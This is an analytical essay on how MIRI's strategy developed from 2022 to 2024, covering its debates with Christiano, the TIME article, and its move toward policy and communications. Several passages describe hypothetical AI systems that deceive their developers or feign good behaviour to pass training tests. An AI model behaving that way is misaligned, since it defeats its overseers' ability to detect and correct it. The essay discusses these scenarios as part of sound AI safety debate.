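He did not mean that they should give up. Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's odds of survival, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) for a chance of survival *p*, on a scale where every doubling of the odds counts the same. Going from a one in 1,000 chance to one in 500 therefore earns as much dignity as going from one in three to one in two, because both double the odds. This does not change which of two plans is better, since a higher chance of survival always means higher odds. It changes how worthwhile a tiny improvement feels, and Yudkowsky thought people would work better for a goal they could reach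 than for one they expected to miss.

Most of Yudkowsky's practical advice concerned honesty. He warned against picking a clever scheme and acting as if it would work, because people who do this usually need a second comforting assumption soon after, then a third, and end up planning for a world that does not exist. He thought people who kept an accurate picture of the world would be better able to use any unexpected opportunity. He also warned against desperate or unethical acts, which he expected to make survival less likely.

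The post ended with an imagined reader asking whether it was an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answered that of course it was, then called it a preview of what he might need to say later if things became that desperate, and told the reader to decide from the evidence which was true. Some people took the post for a joke and others for MIRI's official policy. MIRI had adopted no such strategy, but the pessimism was real, and Yudkowsky had already talked about trying to "die with more dignity" in the discussion the previous September. Almost two years after the post, people on another forum were still arguing about it, and one who defended MIRI's honesty called the post needlessly confusing. That criticism seems right, because explaining its views was one of MIRI's main activities in 2022, and its best-known statement of them left readers unsure whether it was serious.

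### Christiano's reply and MIRI's answers

Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, responded to *AGI Ruin* within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed with much of it, including that many alignment projects avoided the main difficulties. He also thought that AI systems might well take control from humanity deliberately and permanently, that they might be able to do so soon, and that people might not agree about the danger until it was already serious. He disagreed mostly about how much people could do before the critical moment.

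Christiano accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagreed that they could learn little from experiments beforehand. He thought Yudkowsky often treated the first claim as if it implied the second. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures and see which remedies work. Christiano worried that nothing forces companies to solve the problem before they go ahead, which makes it a harder problem for institutions than for science. *AGI Ruin* had already partly answered the case for experiments. Some failures, such as a system deceiving its developers because it expects to get away with it, may first appear when the system is dangerous. Researchers can try to produce these failures early, but that protects people only if they foresee all the important ones and the remedies still work later. Experiments might therefore miss something fatal,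 though this doesn't show that they probably will.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about the pace of change. Yudkowsky tended to describe a single failure followed by sudden disaster. Christiano expected weaker AIs to transform research or cause trouble in more ordinary ways well before any AI could overpower humanity with new technology. In the 2021 conversations he had argued that GPT-3 was already essentially the right kind of technology and would become more useful fairly predictably as developers gave it more computing power. Yudkowsky expected the decisive step to come as a surprise. He told Ngo that he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were on the market, but two months later toned this down to a very tentative guess. Companies have since sold driverless taxi rides in several cities. Yudkowsky also said he would not be surprised by online companions that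 could hold impressively humanlike conversations, and those did appear. So far events look more like Christiano's account, though the dispute was chiefly about systems more powerful than any that existed then.

**Pivotal acts and help from AI.** Christiano thought that looking for one decisive act was a mistake. Aligned systems could lower the risk in many smaller ways, for example by doing alignment research or by giving convincing demonstrations of what unaligned systems might do. He thought people could use such research because checking an idea is much easier than having it. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that he had never seen a plausible account of how work people could check would add up to powerful results they could trust without being able to check. The two were partly talking about different systems. Yudkowsky had in mind a superintelligence that might deceive the people reading its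 work, while Christiano had in mind a system not much better than a good researcher. Their main disagreement was over how much alignment research an AI could do before it became dangerous, which nobody knew in 2022.

Christiano considered natural selection a weak analogy for training AI, because developers can shape training deliberately. He preferred to compare it to breeding animals. He thought that humans carefully bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would quite likely have both traits, at least up to the present range of human ability. MIRI replied that evolution has produced a general intelligence, while breeders never have. Both comparisons are relevant, but neither justifies much confidence.

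Christiano thought Yudkowsky was confident that alignment is very hard largely because he had worked on it himself. But Christiano argued that society had put very little effort into the problem, and that MIRI would probably have failed at most of the problems that established sciences solve routinely. He therefore considered MIRI's failure to find a formula for a system that accepts correction weak evidence that nobody could build one. He concluded that people mostly did not know how hard alignment was, and that it might well be very hard.

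This last criticism is a good one, and it fits the 2020 verdict, when Soares could not say whether the theory, the subject or MIRI's own work was to blame. MIRI's reply, as a staff member put it in 2022, was that its research had produced results, but too slowly to matter before AGI. Most of *AGI Ruin* also concerns gradient descent and would stand if MIRI had never tried to replace it, so Yudkowsky had not simply generalised from his own failure. But his judgement of everybody else's work went beyond those arguments. In the 2021 discussion he praised a few people, such as Christiano and Olah, but said that the rest of the field's work was mostly fake, pointless or predictable, and that more money would mainly produce more of it. That judgement depends on being able to tell early which research will succeed, and MIRI had recently been wrong about its own research.

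### Why MIRI did not turn to advocacy

MIRI had money to spare and saw technical work as nearly hopeless, but it did not yet ask governments to stop AGI from being built. It later explained that an international agreement had seemed so hard to reach and enforce that MIRI still had more hope in alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares had said much the same at the time.

Someone in the September 2021 discussion asked whether it was hopeless to try to make every AGI project harder by frightening the public about the research. Yudkowsky replied that this might gain "3 months of delay", or perhaps two years, but would lose a great deal of goodwill, and everyone would die anyway. He also thought officials might use the public's fear as a reason to build AGI themselves, and he considered governments much more hopeless than DeepMind. He had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing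 industry, but said that Earth "was never going to go down that route".

A week or so later Yudkowsky discussed governments with Ngo. He thought the best case on record was how the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided nuclear war, which included setting up a direct line between their leaders. He doubted that present governments could manage even that. He thought any given government would, more likely than not, prepare for AGI no better than governments had prepared for the 2007 mortgage defaults. During the pandemic, American regulators had stopped hospitals from using their own Covid tests while the official ones gave bad results.

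Ngo thought Yudkowsky was choosing the gloomiest reading of each event. He argued that the pandemic could equally show that governments will restrict a new technology at enormous cost because of a small risk, and that few people would have predicted the lockdowns. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not known lockdowns were possible, but he still thought Ngo was looking for a flattering description of a disaster. He argued that a government that readily restricted risky technology would have banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

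Soares, in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), used a ban on gain-of-function research as his main example. Early in 2021 he had advised effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, to push for better policy on biological risks as practice for AI. He argued that this should have been far easier than changing AI policy, because the pandemic had just killed millions of people and gain-of-function research was backed only by a few scientists who found it interesting, while some of the strongest economic forces in the world were behind AI. He wrote that by October 2022 the effective altruists had achieved approximately nothing.

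Several readers thought Soares was drawing too much from one case. One listed threats that governments had handled sensibly, including the Y2K bug and the insecure nuclear weapons of the former Soviet Union. Another doubted that anyone had made a serious attempt, since nobody in the discussion could name the campaigns that were supposed to have failed. A third had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic and concluded that it was neglected and surprisingly easy to influence. A reader who defended Soares replied that AGI was harder than anything governments had dealt with, so their past successes were not good enough. If so, the failure on gain-of-function research added little to the argument, because Soares would have expected governments to fail on AGI even if they had handled that research well.

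Christiano's reply to *AGI Ruin* challenged Yudkowsky's pessimism about governments. Yudkowsky's remaining hope was that a company would use AGI to force a policy on the world, such as a limit on powerful computers. Christiano agreed that persuading governments to adopt such a policy would be a remarkable success by historical standards, but he thought it was much more likely than Yudkowsky believed survival to be. He also thought that Yudkowsky did not seem to know enough about government to be so sure it could not happen.

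The length of the delay matters as much as the chance of getting one. Suppose, with invented numbers, the chance of solving alignment in time is 1%, and MIRI could raise it to 2% by backing research. A two-year delay might raise it to only 1.2%, so research would be the better choice even if advocacy were certain to win the delay. An international halt of several decades might raise it to 50%. Advocating for that halt would be better than research if it had more than about a 2% chance of success, leaving aside any harm the advocacy might do.

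Yudkowsky's question about what a delay was for is therefore a good argument against a short delay but not a long one, because he believed that researchers could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and could safely retry. *AGI Ruin* says that a long halt would require progress in both computer hardware and software to stop across the whole Earth. His only objection to such a halt was that he believed it would never happen. But the less hope he had in research, the smaller the chance of a halt needed to be for it to be worth pursuing.

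MIRI's decision not to campaign followed from its stated beliefs. It thought a worldwide halt was even less likely than a technical breakthrough, and that campaigning could well make things worse. But it had done little to test these beliefs. Its published reasons were a few historical comparisons and the recent behaviour of governments in the pandemic. With about $20 million and no main programme, it could have hired a few people who knew how governments work to talk quietly to officials, with little risk of causing panic. It did not seriously reconsider until 2023, when the public and policymakers reacted to the danger from AI more sensibly than it had expected.

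## 2023: the decision to put policy and communication first

MIRI had stayed out of politics because it thought a worldwide halt to advanced AI development was even less likely than a technical breakthrough. In 2023 it came to see a halt as the more likely of the two. MIRI (2023) announced in October that it had shifted towards broad public communication and that technical research was no longer its top priority. It explained its reasons the following January in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

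### ChatGPT and the public

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, in November 2022, and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. In the January update, MIRI wrote that these models impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. MIRI already thought AGI might be close, but those staff now found it more plausible that building an AI able to destroy the world would take few or no further advances in algorithms. The models' performance was evidence about how much time was left, but not much evidence about how hard alignment was.

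By late 2022 some of MIRI's staff were saying in public that companies should stop building towards AGI, but without much hope. One of them later recalled that they did so mostly on principle, and because they had no better idea than to share their real views. They became more optimistic about policy only during 2023, as they saw how people responded.

In February Yudkowsky gave an interview to *Bankless*, a cryptocurrency podcast, and the reception pleasantly surprised MIRI. Friends also told him that when people outside the AI industry first heard that AGI might cause human extinction, they tended to say that maybe nobody should build it. Yudkowsky found this saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of trying to get people inside the industry to take the danger seriously.

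### The *TIME* article

On 29 March TIME published Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023). He was responding to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, which asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short. Researchers had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the abilities of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe, even just safe enough not to kill everyone, could easily take at least half that time.

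Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the large GPU clusters that companies use to train their most powerful systems, and would track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and lower the cap over the years as better algorithms let developers build equally capable systems with less computing power. He might have exempted systems trained only on biology and not on text from the internet, but he would have dropped the exemption at once if it complicated matters.

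He also wrote about enforcement, because a ban that one country can ignore only moves the work to that country. If a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, the others should fear the cluster more than a war and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear powers would run some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

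The press concentrated on this passage. One trade publication ran the headline *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the likelihood that his proposals would start a nuclear war. Yudkowsky later explained that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first or on datacentres. He meant that a country should not be able to protect a forbidden datacentre from conventional attack by threatening nuclear retaliation.

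That is how deterrence normally works, and it follows from his belief that the datacentre would otherwise kill everyone, including the people who built it. *Vice*'s objection is much stronger for a reader who puts the chance of that at 5%. Such a reader could support a treaty and still think bombing a nuclear power was more dangerous. Gretta Duleba, who helped edit the article and later joined MIRI, called the wording about airstrikes a mistake because nobody involved had foreseen how people would take it.

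The article still reached far more people than anything MIRI had published. It was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and a reporter asked about it at a White House press briefing. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the clip of the briefing to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which officials dismiss a warning about a comet.

### Scientists, company heads and senators

MIRI also gave weight to other people's public warnings about AI. It thought the statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, were pivotal. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic then joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war.

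In December Bourgon was one of sixteen guests at a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking each guest for their "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, while senators and their staff took notes. MIRI said it would not have predicted this at the start of the year. It had already announced its change of strategy two months earlier, but the forum suggested that the interest was lasting.

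All this is good evidence that influential people had become willing to discuss extinction, but much weaker evidence that they would support a halt. The company heads who signed the statement went on building more powerful systems, and a senator can ask for a probability without committing to anything. In 2021 Yudkowsky had expected that frightening the public would lose a great deal of goodwill and gain only a short delay. By the end of 2023 MIRI had reason to think he had been too pessimistic about the goodwill, but it had learned little about how much delay public alarm could bring.

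MIRI had also worried for years that talking about how powerful AI could become would only excite people and speed up its development. By October 2023, many of its staff thought silence no longer helped, since AI already had the world's attention and money. Duleba wrote that MIRI had grown used to failing to persuade people in technology and had wrongly expected the same from everyone else. Many staff had avoided the subject even with friends and family, partly because they did not want to frighten them, but Duleba wrote that she thought it was time to "freak them out."

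### New leaders

The October announcement also introduced new leaders. Malo Bourgon, who had already run the organisation day to day for years, became chief executive, a change MIRI had tried out from February and made official in June. Soares became president and kept his seat on the board. Yudkowsky became the board's chair, which MIRI said reflected how much influence his views already had.

Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths. He thought Bourgon was better placed than he was to use the new political opportunities. In a discussion of the announcement, Bourgon said it had been rough for MIRI that both its founder and its chief executive showed their despair so openly.

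MIRI hired two senior managers. Lisa Thiergart, who had worked in machine-learning laboratories and start-ups, led research. Duleba, a former engineering manager at Google who had since become a relationship counsellor, led communications. MIRI also continued to fund technical research. Because Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical directions were promising, the board gave each of them a separate budget for the work he preferred.

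### The January 2024 strategy

MIRI now had three objectives. The first was policy work to make the major governments more likely to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them from malicious or careless users. The second was communication, which mainly supported the policy work by explaining MIRI's views to a broad audience. Research came third and included alignment work and studies to support policy. MIRI doubted that the alignment work would have time to succeed without a halt.

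If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. Governments that are not yet worried enough to stop AI might still accept this as a precaution. It would also save time in an emergency, because officials cannot close datacentres quickly if they do not know where the chips are.

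MIRI thought such groundwork might matter most after a major AI disaster that left humanity alive. Fifteen months earlier, Soares had argued that warning shots of this kind probably would not change much. The two views are compatible if a disaster leads to change only when someone has already prepared a response, but MIRI did not say whether this was its reasoning or whether Soares had changed his mind.

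MIRI wanted the halt to end eventually, and said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. But regulators might find it very hard to tell when it was safe to start again. Soares suggested that researchers should meanwhile try to make people more intelligent, or copy human brains into computers (uploading). He thought this was much less risky than building an AI from scratch, and that success would be easier to recognise. The enhanced people could then work on alignment. Yudkowsky agreed, and both thought humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of ability.

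This was more pessimistic than the *TIME* article, in which Yudkowsky had written that safety might take thirty years or more. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, quoted a later post in which Yudkowsky no longer believed that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would be enough without enhancement. Yudkowsky thought existing institutions could not tell real alignment work from bogus work.

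A halt would therefore have to last until enhancement succeeded, and readers disagreed about how long that might take. One thought selecting embryos for intelligence would take decades or generations. Another replied that scientists already knew of enough gene variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points. Even if that is right, the children would need more than twenty years to grow up and become researchers. Others were alarmed by uploading, because whoever owns the computer has absolute power over the person inside it. When readers asked whether MIRI would fund research on enhancement, which its plan depended on, a staff member said it would probably encourage others to do the research rather than fund it.

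In the autumn of 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers when they expected AGI. The median answer was 9 years. The mean was higher, at 14.6 years, partly because one researcher said 52 years, while the majority said less than 10. If safety needs thirty years of work, as Yudkowsky had suggested in *TIME*, then nearly everyone in the poll expected AGI to arrive before that work would be finished.

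A short deadline is bad for diplomacy too, but only the agreement has to come before AGI. If governments sign it in time and keep to it, the research and the enhancement can happen afterwards. Without an agreement, all the research has to fit into the same nine years.

### Thiergart's dissent

One of MIRI's new managers disagreed with the strategy, which put research third, and MIRI printed her objection in a footnote. The footnote identifies her only as "Lisa", but Lisa Thiergart, the new head of research, is the only Lisa whom MIRI thanks for help with the post.

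Thiergart agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for effective regulation, but she thought its advantage over other groups in the medium to long term lay in research. She wanted it to keep a substantial research effort and hire more people to run experiments, not simply return to its old agenda. This research would support regulation, for example by helping to set safety standards, and could draw on Agent Foundations for theory.

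Thiergart also wanted to address different people. MIRI was preparing philosophical arguments for the general public, but she thought there was a greater shortage of technical arguments, preferably backed by experiments, for regulators, decision-makers at AI companies, and scientists who advise governments. She expected to achieve more by influencing those companies and building agreement among researchers than by hoping for major regulation within one to three years.

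Her example was that a regulator who wants to forbid dangerous systems needs something to measure, and nobody yet knew which measurements would reliably show that a system was dangerous. She considered this question a priority for at least the next year or two, and thought groups outside the AI companies should help answer it.

This objection is strong because it accepts most of MIRI's reasoning and still reaches a different plan. It is weaker if MIRI was right that only a halt would be enough. Companies are unlikely to shut themselves down because of a good technical report, and a safety standard lets them continue once they meet it. But officials would need much of the same knowledge to define and enforce a halt. MIRI soon acted on part of her advice. Harlan Stewart, who wrote its newsletter, announced a new technical governance team that included Thiergart.

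### How small changes can reverse a ranking

MIRI described its policy work as "very unlikely to save us" but said that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. Reorganising around a plan with so little hope can be reasonable, even after a single year of encouraging news, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that in 2022 MIRI thought alignment research had a 2% chance of succeeding before AGI. Suppose it also thought governments had a 2% chance of agreeing to a halt of several decades, which would give people an even chance of solving alignment. The chance of getting a halt and then solving alignment would have been 1%. Now suppose that by the end of 2023 the chance of research succeeding without a halt had fallen to 1.5%, and the chance of a halt had risen to 4%.

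| | 2022 | End of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research solves alignment without a halt | 2% | 1.5% |
| Governments agree to a long halt | 2% | 4% |
| Governments agree, and people solve alignment during the halt | 1% | 2% |

The halt is now the better route, although it still fails 98 times in 100. Neither change alone would have put it ahead. If only research's chance of success had fallen, research would still lead by 1.5% to 1%, and if only the chance of a halt had risen, the two would be level at 2%. MIRI likewise cited both less hope in technical solutions and more hope in communication.

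The example also shows how fragile such a ranking is. When both chances are tiny, a difference of half a percentage point decides MIRI's whole strategy, and nobody can estimate these chances that precisely. Being slightly too pessimistic about research would have been enough to make MIRI's decision wrong.

One LessWrong reader, aysja, thought this assessment was too pessimistic. By aysja's count, only ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. A problem can look hopeless shortly before somebody solves it. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they believed carried light, until Einstein showed that they did not need it. This is a good reason not to put the chance of success at zero, but it does not help much in choosing a strategy for an organisation whose leaders had spent two years looking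 for an original approach to alignment and had not found one.

### GPT-4 and human values

In October 2023, three months before MIRI published its full reasons, Matthew Barnett raised a more specific challenge in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He argued that GPT-4 should have made MIRI more hopeful about alignment. If he was right, MIRI had responded only to the discouraging evidence from the new models.

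Barnett distinguished three things that people often confuse. An AI may *understand* human values, meaning it can predict what people would approve of. Its developers may be able to *specify* those values, meaning they have a function they can use to rate how good any outcome is. And the AI may *care* about the values and act on them. Barnett's argument was about specification. He agreed that MIRI had always expected a very capable AI to understand human values, and that GPT-4 did not show how to make an AI care about them.

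MIRI's well-known examples suggested that it was hard to specify what an AI should do. One was the robot told to fill a cauldron. In another of Yudkowsky's stories, a man asks a genie to get his mother far away from a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. Soares had written in 2016 that it would be "no easy task" to extract people's preferences safely from a model of a human. Yet GPT-4 usually did what its users meant instead of what they literally said, and gave sensible answers to moral questions. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to describe an outcome to such a model, ask whether it was good, and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's.

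Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misunderstood the stories, and that he himself had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict which outcomes people would approve of. He argued that the complexity of human values makes it harder to get them into an AI's own *preferences*, where every detail has to end up in the right place, and that an AI's ability to predict those values does not put them there. He compared GPT-4's abilities to good ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which are useful but do not address the main difficulty. He saw a little hope in language models, because human sentences might become an essential part of how an AI thinks, but he considered the success of deep learning far worse news because its systems are so opaque.

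Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked how anyone would use GPT-4's answers to align a more powerful system. He compared this to programming an AI to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good. That takes very few lines of code, he argued, but nobody thinks it solves part of alignment. Another reader thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and see everything it was considering.

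Bensinger also repeated MIRI's argument that "reality bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has bad goals. A reader objected that developers can make reality bite back against bad goals too, by making half the training examples tests of good behaviour and correcting every failure. Bensinger answered that an AI with an unrelated goal, such as calculating digits of pi, might work out that behaving well would help it get what it wants. It would then pass every test, and training would have nothing to correct. That is possible, but the two sides disagreed about whether training tends to produce such an AI or one that simply behaves well, and GPT-4 did not settle the question.

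Soares gave the best answer to Barnett's actual point. He thought the hard part of specification had always been describing what is good in a way that still holds when a very powerful system optimises for it as hard as it can. Everyday judgement, such as knowing what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, was not the hard part. Suppose a model scores outcomes correctly in all but one case in a million. A person who asks it for advice may never notice the mistakes, but a superintelligence that searches billions of possible futures for the one the model scores highest may well choose a mistake, because some of the mistakes score higher than anything really good.

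Soares remembered predicting, around the beginning of 2022, that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions, so he saw nothing in GPT-4 to change his mind. A reader pointed out that GPT-3 had appeared in 2020, so Soares might already have adjusted his expectations by then. Barnett asked him to name a moral reasoning task that people could do but models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and seeing whether it would think of pointing a superintelligence at what people would want after long reflection. This is a poor test of ordinary moral judgement, since hardly any humans have thought of that idea either, and Soares acknowledged that it was only loosely related to the question.

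Barnett's point was limited but valid. A MIRI researcher whom Barnett quoted admitted that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to become so good with language so early. In 2015 and 2016 MIRI had rated its progress on value specification among the lowest of all its research areas, so developers had now solved at least the everyday part of a hard problem with almost no extra effort.

The harder MIRI had thought specification was, the more this should have changed its strategy. In the invented example, the 1.5% chance for research might combine a 60% chance of specifying a good goal with a 2.5% chance of making an AI pursue it. If GPT-4 raised the first figure to 90%, research would have a 2.25% chance and would overtake the halt. A halt would gain less, because people with decades to spare would probably have solved specification anyway. If MIRI had already put the first figure at 90%,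 a rise to 95% would hardly matter. Soares said that specification was less than a fifth of the whole problem and that he had long expected people to get around most of it by such indirect methods. On that view, MIRI was justified in keeping its ranking, but its public examples had given outsiders good reason to think it expected specification to be harder.

Dai had told MIRI since 2011 that it was too confident it could solve alignment quickly, and he now thought it was too confident that nobody could. He put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about 50%, well below MIRI's near certainty, but thought this was more than enough to justify a pause. He feared that if alignment seemed to go well for a few years, MIRI would lose its credibility and damage that of everyone else who had called for a pause. A MIRI staff member accepted the first risk, saying that people *should* trust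 MIRI less if its predictions failed, but this reply doesn't address the harm to other advocates.

### MIRI's advantage in policy

Even if a halt was the more hopeful route, MIRI still had to ask how much it could contribute to one. It had said in its *2018 Update* that its comparative advantage lay in research, not outreach, and most of its experience since then was also in research.

In the example, suppose that MIRI's work could raise the chance of success through research by a tenth, from 1.5% to 1.65%. If MIRI were equally good at policy, it could raise the chance of success through policy from 2% to 2.2%, a bigger gain. If it were only half as good at policy, it would raise that chance to 2.1%, and research would be the better use of its time. With these numbers, policy is the better choice only if MIRI is more than three quarters as effective at policy as at research.

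There was some evidence that MIRI could be effective at communication. The *TIME* article had found a huge audience, and a member of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that measures how such articles affect readers, said its results for this one were "pretty good". Yudkowsky was well known, and MIRI had no AI product to sell. Few others were giving the same message, and one reader observed that until recently almost nobody in Washington had argued for a global moratorium on the grounds that alignment was too hard. The 2018 argument that plenty of other people were already doing outreach applied much less to the demand for a moratorium.

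MIRI had accomplished far less in policy. Bourgon said in October that talking directly to policymakers was "pretty far outside of our area of expertise", though he wanted to explore it and was already meeting MIRI's contacts in government. American law also limits how much of its budget, including staff time, a charity like MIRI can spend on lobbying. Duleba did not expect MIRI to set up a policy division, and preferred to give technical advice to allies such as the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. A reader replied that charities often get round the limit by founding a sister organisation.

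MIRI was also giving up less than its history suggests, because Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had a research direction they believed in, and MIRI's research skill was worth little without one. Even as a mediocre advocate, it could therefore do more good than by continuing as before. The case for advocacy is weaker if the alternatives include the technical work on regulation that Thiergart proposed, for which MIRI already had some of the necessary skills.

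MIRI's choice to put communication ahead of alignment research follows from its stated beliefs. Putting policy first also depended on MIRI learning to influence governments or finding allies who already knew how, and in January 2024 it had little evidence that it would do either.

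## 2024: ending the Agent Foundations team and building new ones

MIRI reorganized around its new priorities in 2024. It hired writers, set up a team to study how governments could enforce limits on AI, and at the end of June parted with the mathematicians who worked on Agent Foundations. It could have afforded to keep them, and some supporters did not see why a group that wanted to gain time for alignment research would let go of people doing it.

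### The communications strategy

MIRI published its communications strategy on 29 May, in a post by Gretta Duleba, the communications manager. It aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, worldwide. Duleba thought the concessions legislators trade to build coalitions could easily leave a law meant to keep humanity alive too weak to work. She thought policymakers would pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they came to believe that misaligned smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, "including their children". In the meantime, MIRI repeated its January request for an off switch.

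The strategy put policymakers and their staff first. Some of them could not judge technical claims, so MIRI also wanted to reach the people they ask for advice, especially those with experience in national security. It did not expect to convince most recognised AI experts and did not think it had to. It wanted to reach the general public because elected officials try to please voters. Most of the material for these audiences would be introductory, but MIRI also meant to keep arguing with technical people, since only they could hold its reasoning to a high standard.

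Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, stay within the range of respectable opinion and save MIRI's credibility for when it mattered. She refused for three reasons. Many other groups were already being diplomatic, and she said many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave a weaker message in public, so few people were making the blunt case. She also thought audiences recognise political speech and discount it. Her most important reason was that MIRI was asking for drastic measures, and she thought only the full message would persuade anyone to take them. She accepted that some people might stop inviting MIRI, and that a group so new to politics was probably making mistakes.

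Duleba divided MIRI's output into "rock", which should stay useful for years, and "wave", which responds to the news. Someone might first hear of MIRI on a talk show (wave), look up its website or read its book (rock), and then follow it on social media (wave). MIRI decided to start with rock. It was considering a new website, a short book for general readers, and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to leave out.

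MIRI also decided not to organise protests or grassroots campaigns, though some staff joined protests on their own account. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because other groups were doing that and Duleba thought the abilities that worried MIRI most would appear too late for a demonstration to help. It also did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous. MIRI already depended too heavily on his time and energy, and it was looking for another spokesperson.

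### Objections to the blunt message

Duleba's best reason is the shortage of blunt voices, because it concerns what MIRI could add to other people's efforts. Her argument that audiences discount political speech is weaker. When MIRI posted the strategy on LessWrong, a reader said that the experts who recommend caution presumably know about this discounting and recommend caution anyway. A MIRI staff member replied that the experts' advice suits issues where people can build influence slowly, whereas AI required very fast action by several countries. That is a reason to expect cautious messaging to fail, but it doesn't show that bluntness will succeed, and Duleba herself called MIRI's policy proposals "an incredible longshot".

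Another reader questioned whether MIRI was being candid when it claimed that AI would kill *everyone*. The reader thought an AI that took over might well spare some people, because it cared about them slightly or could gain by trading, and argued that Yudkowsky and Soares had themselves allowed for similar possibilities. Duleba replied that audiences would not find such scenarios reassuring, and that explaining them was a poor use of "weirdness points", the limited patience people have for strange ideas. A third reader pointed out that her own post had rejected advice to save such points. This criticism was fair, because MIRI had promised to say exactly what it believed and could have covered the exception by adding "almost certainly", even though the exception makes little difference to a policymaker, who would want to prevent either outcome.

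Matthew Barnett, who had argued in 2023 that GPT-4 should have made MIRI more hopeful, also objected more broadly that MIRI rarely made predictions about the years before the disaster that would let outsiders test its theory. He put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, and believed several people at MIRI put it above 80% unless the world paused. One reply was that people can predict that a strong chess program will beat a human without being able to predict its moves. Barnett thought this comparison assumed disputed points, such as that AI would be a single player in a game that only one side could win. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was also worried about AI but made more detailed forecasts, argued that the optimists' theories predicted much the same near future as MIRI's, so the lack of early tests counted equally against both.

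Kokotajlo is right about the logic, but MIRI still had a practical problem because it was asking governments to close an industry. An official who hears two confident theories and cannot test either has little reason to act on the more expensive one.

### A larger communications team

At the start of 2024 the communications team consisted of Duleba and Rob Bensinger, who had done most of this work alone since 2014. According to Mitchell Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Harlan Stewart joined in February, and Howe, who had worked in education, and Joe Rogero, a former reliability engineer, joined as writers in late April. Hiring took up much of the early part of the year because MIRI wanted excellent communicators who used only valid arguments and shared its outlook, and few people met all three conditions.

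In the discussion of her strategy, Duleba said she hoped that by the end of the year the new staff could write for MIRI without getting important things wrong, and that MIRI would produce good material much faster and turn down fewer press requests. She would consider the year a failure if everything still depended on a few people, the book was stuck, or nothing had come out.

Stewart revived the newsletter, and Yudkowsky appeared on *PBS News Hour*, but the new website did not launch in 2024 as planned, and some of the team were disappointed by how little public writing came out. The press also asked for fewer interviews than in 2023. At the end of the year Duleba stopped managing the team in order to work with Yudkowsky, and Duncan Sabien, who was already at MIRI, took over some of her duties.

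Part of the delay came from a disagreement about readers. MIRI's senior staff had spent years answering objections from clever people and knew the many ways those people misread its arguments. The new writers had taught difficult subjects to more ordinary audiences, who might not follow a technical argument at all. Each side doubted the other's approach would work. They resolved some of the disagreement at a retreat in August and tried to resolve more by experiment. Rogero tried services that test messages quickly, and Duleba had long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI.

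Howe wrote in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* that another explanation was MIRI's very high standards for its writing, which it held because it cared little about being respectable but a great deal about being credible. For 2025, the team planned to err toward publishing promptly, even when it was not fully satisfied with the wording.

A new team needs time to start, so one slow year is not strong evidence against the change of strategy. But MIRI had chosen communication partly because the *TIME* article showed that it could attract attention, and a year later it was still learning which explanations persuaded newcomers.

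### The Technical Governance Team

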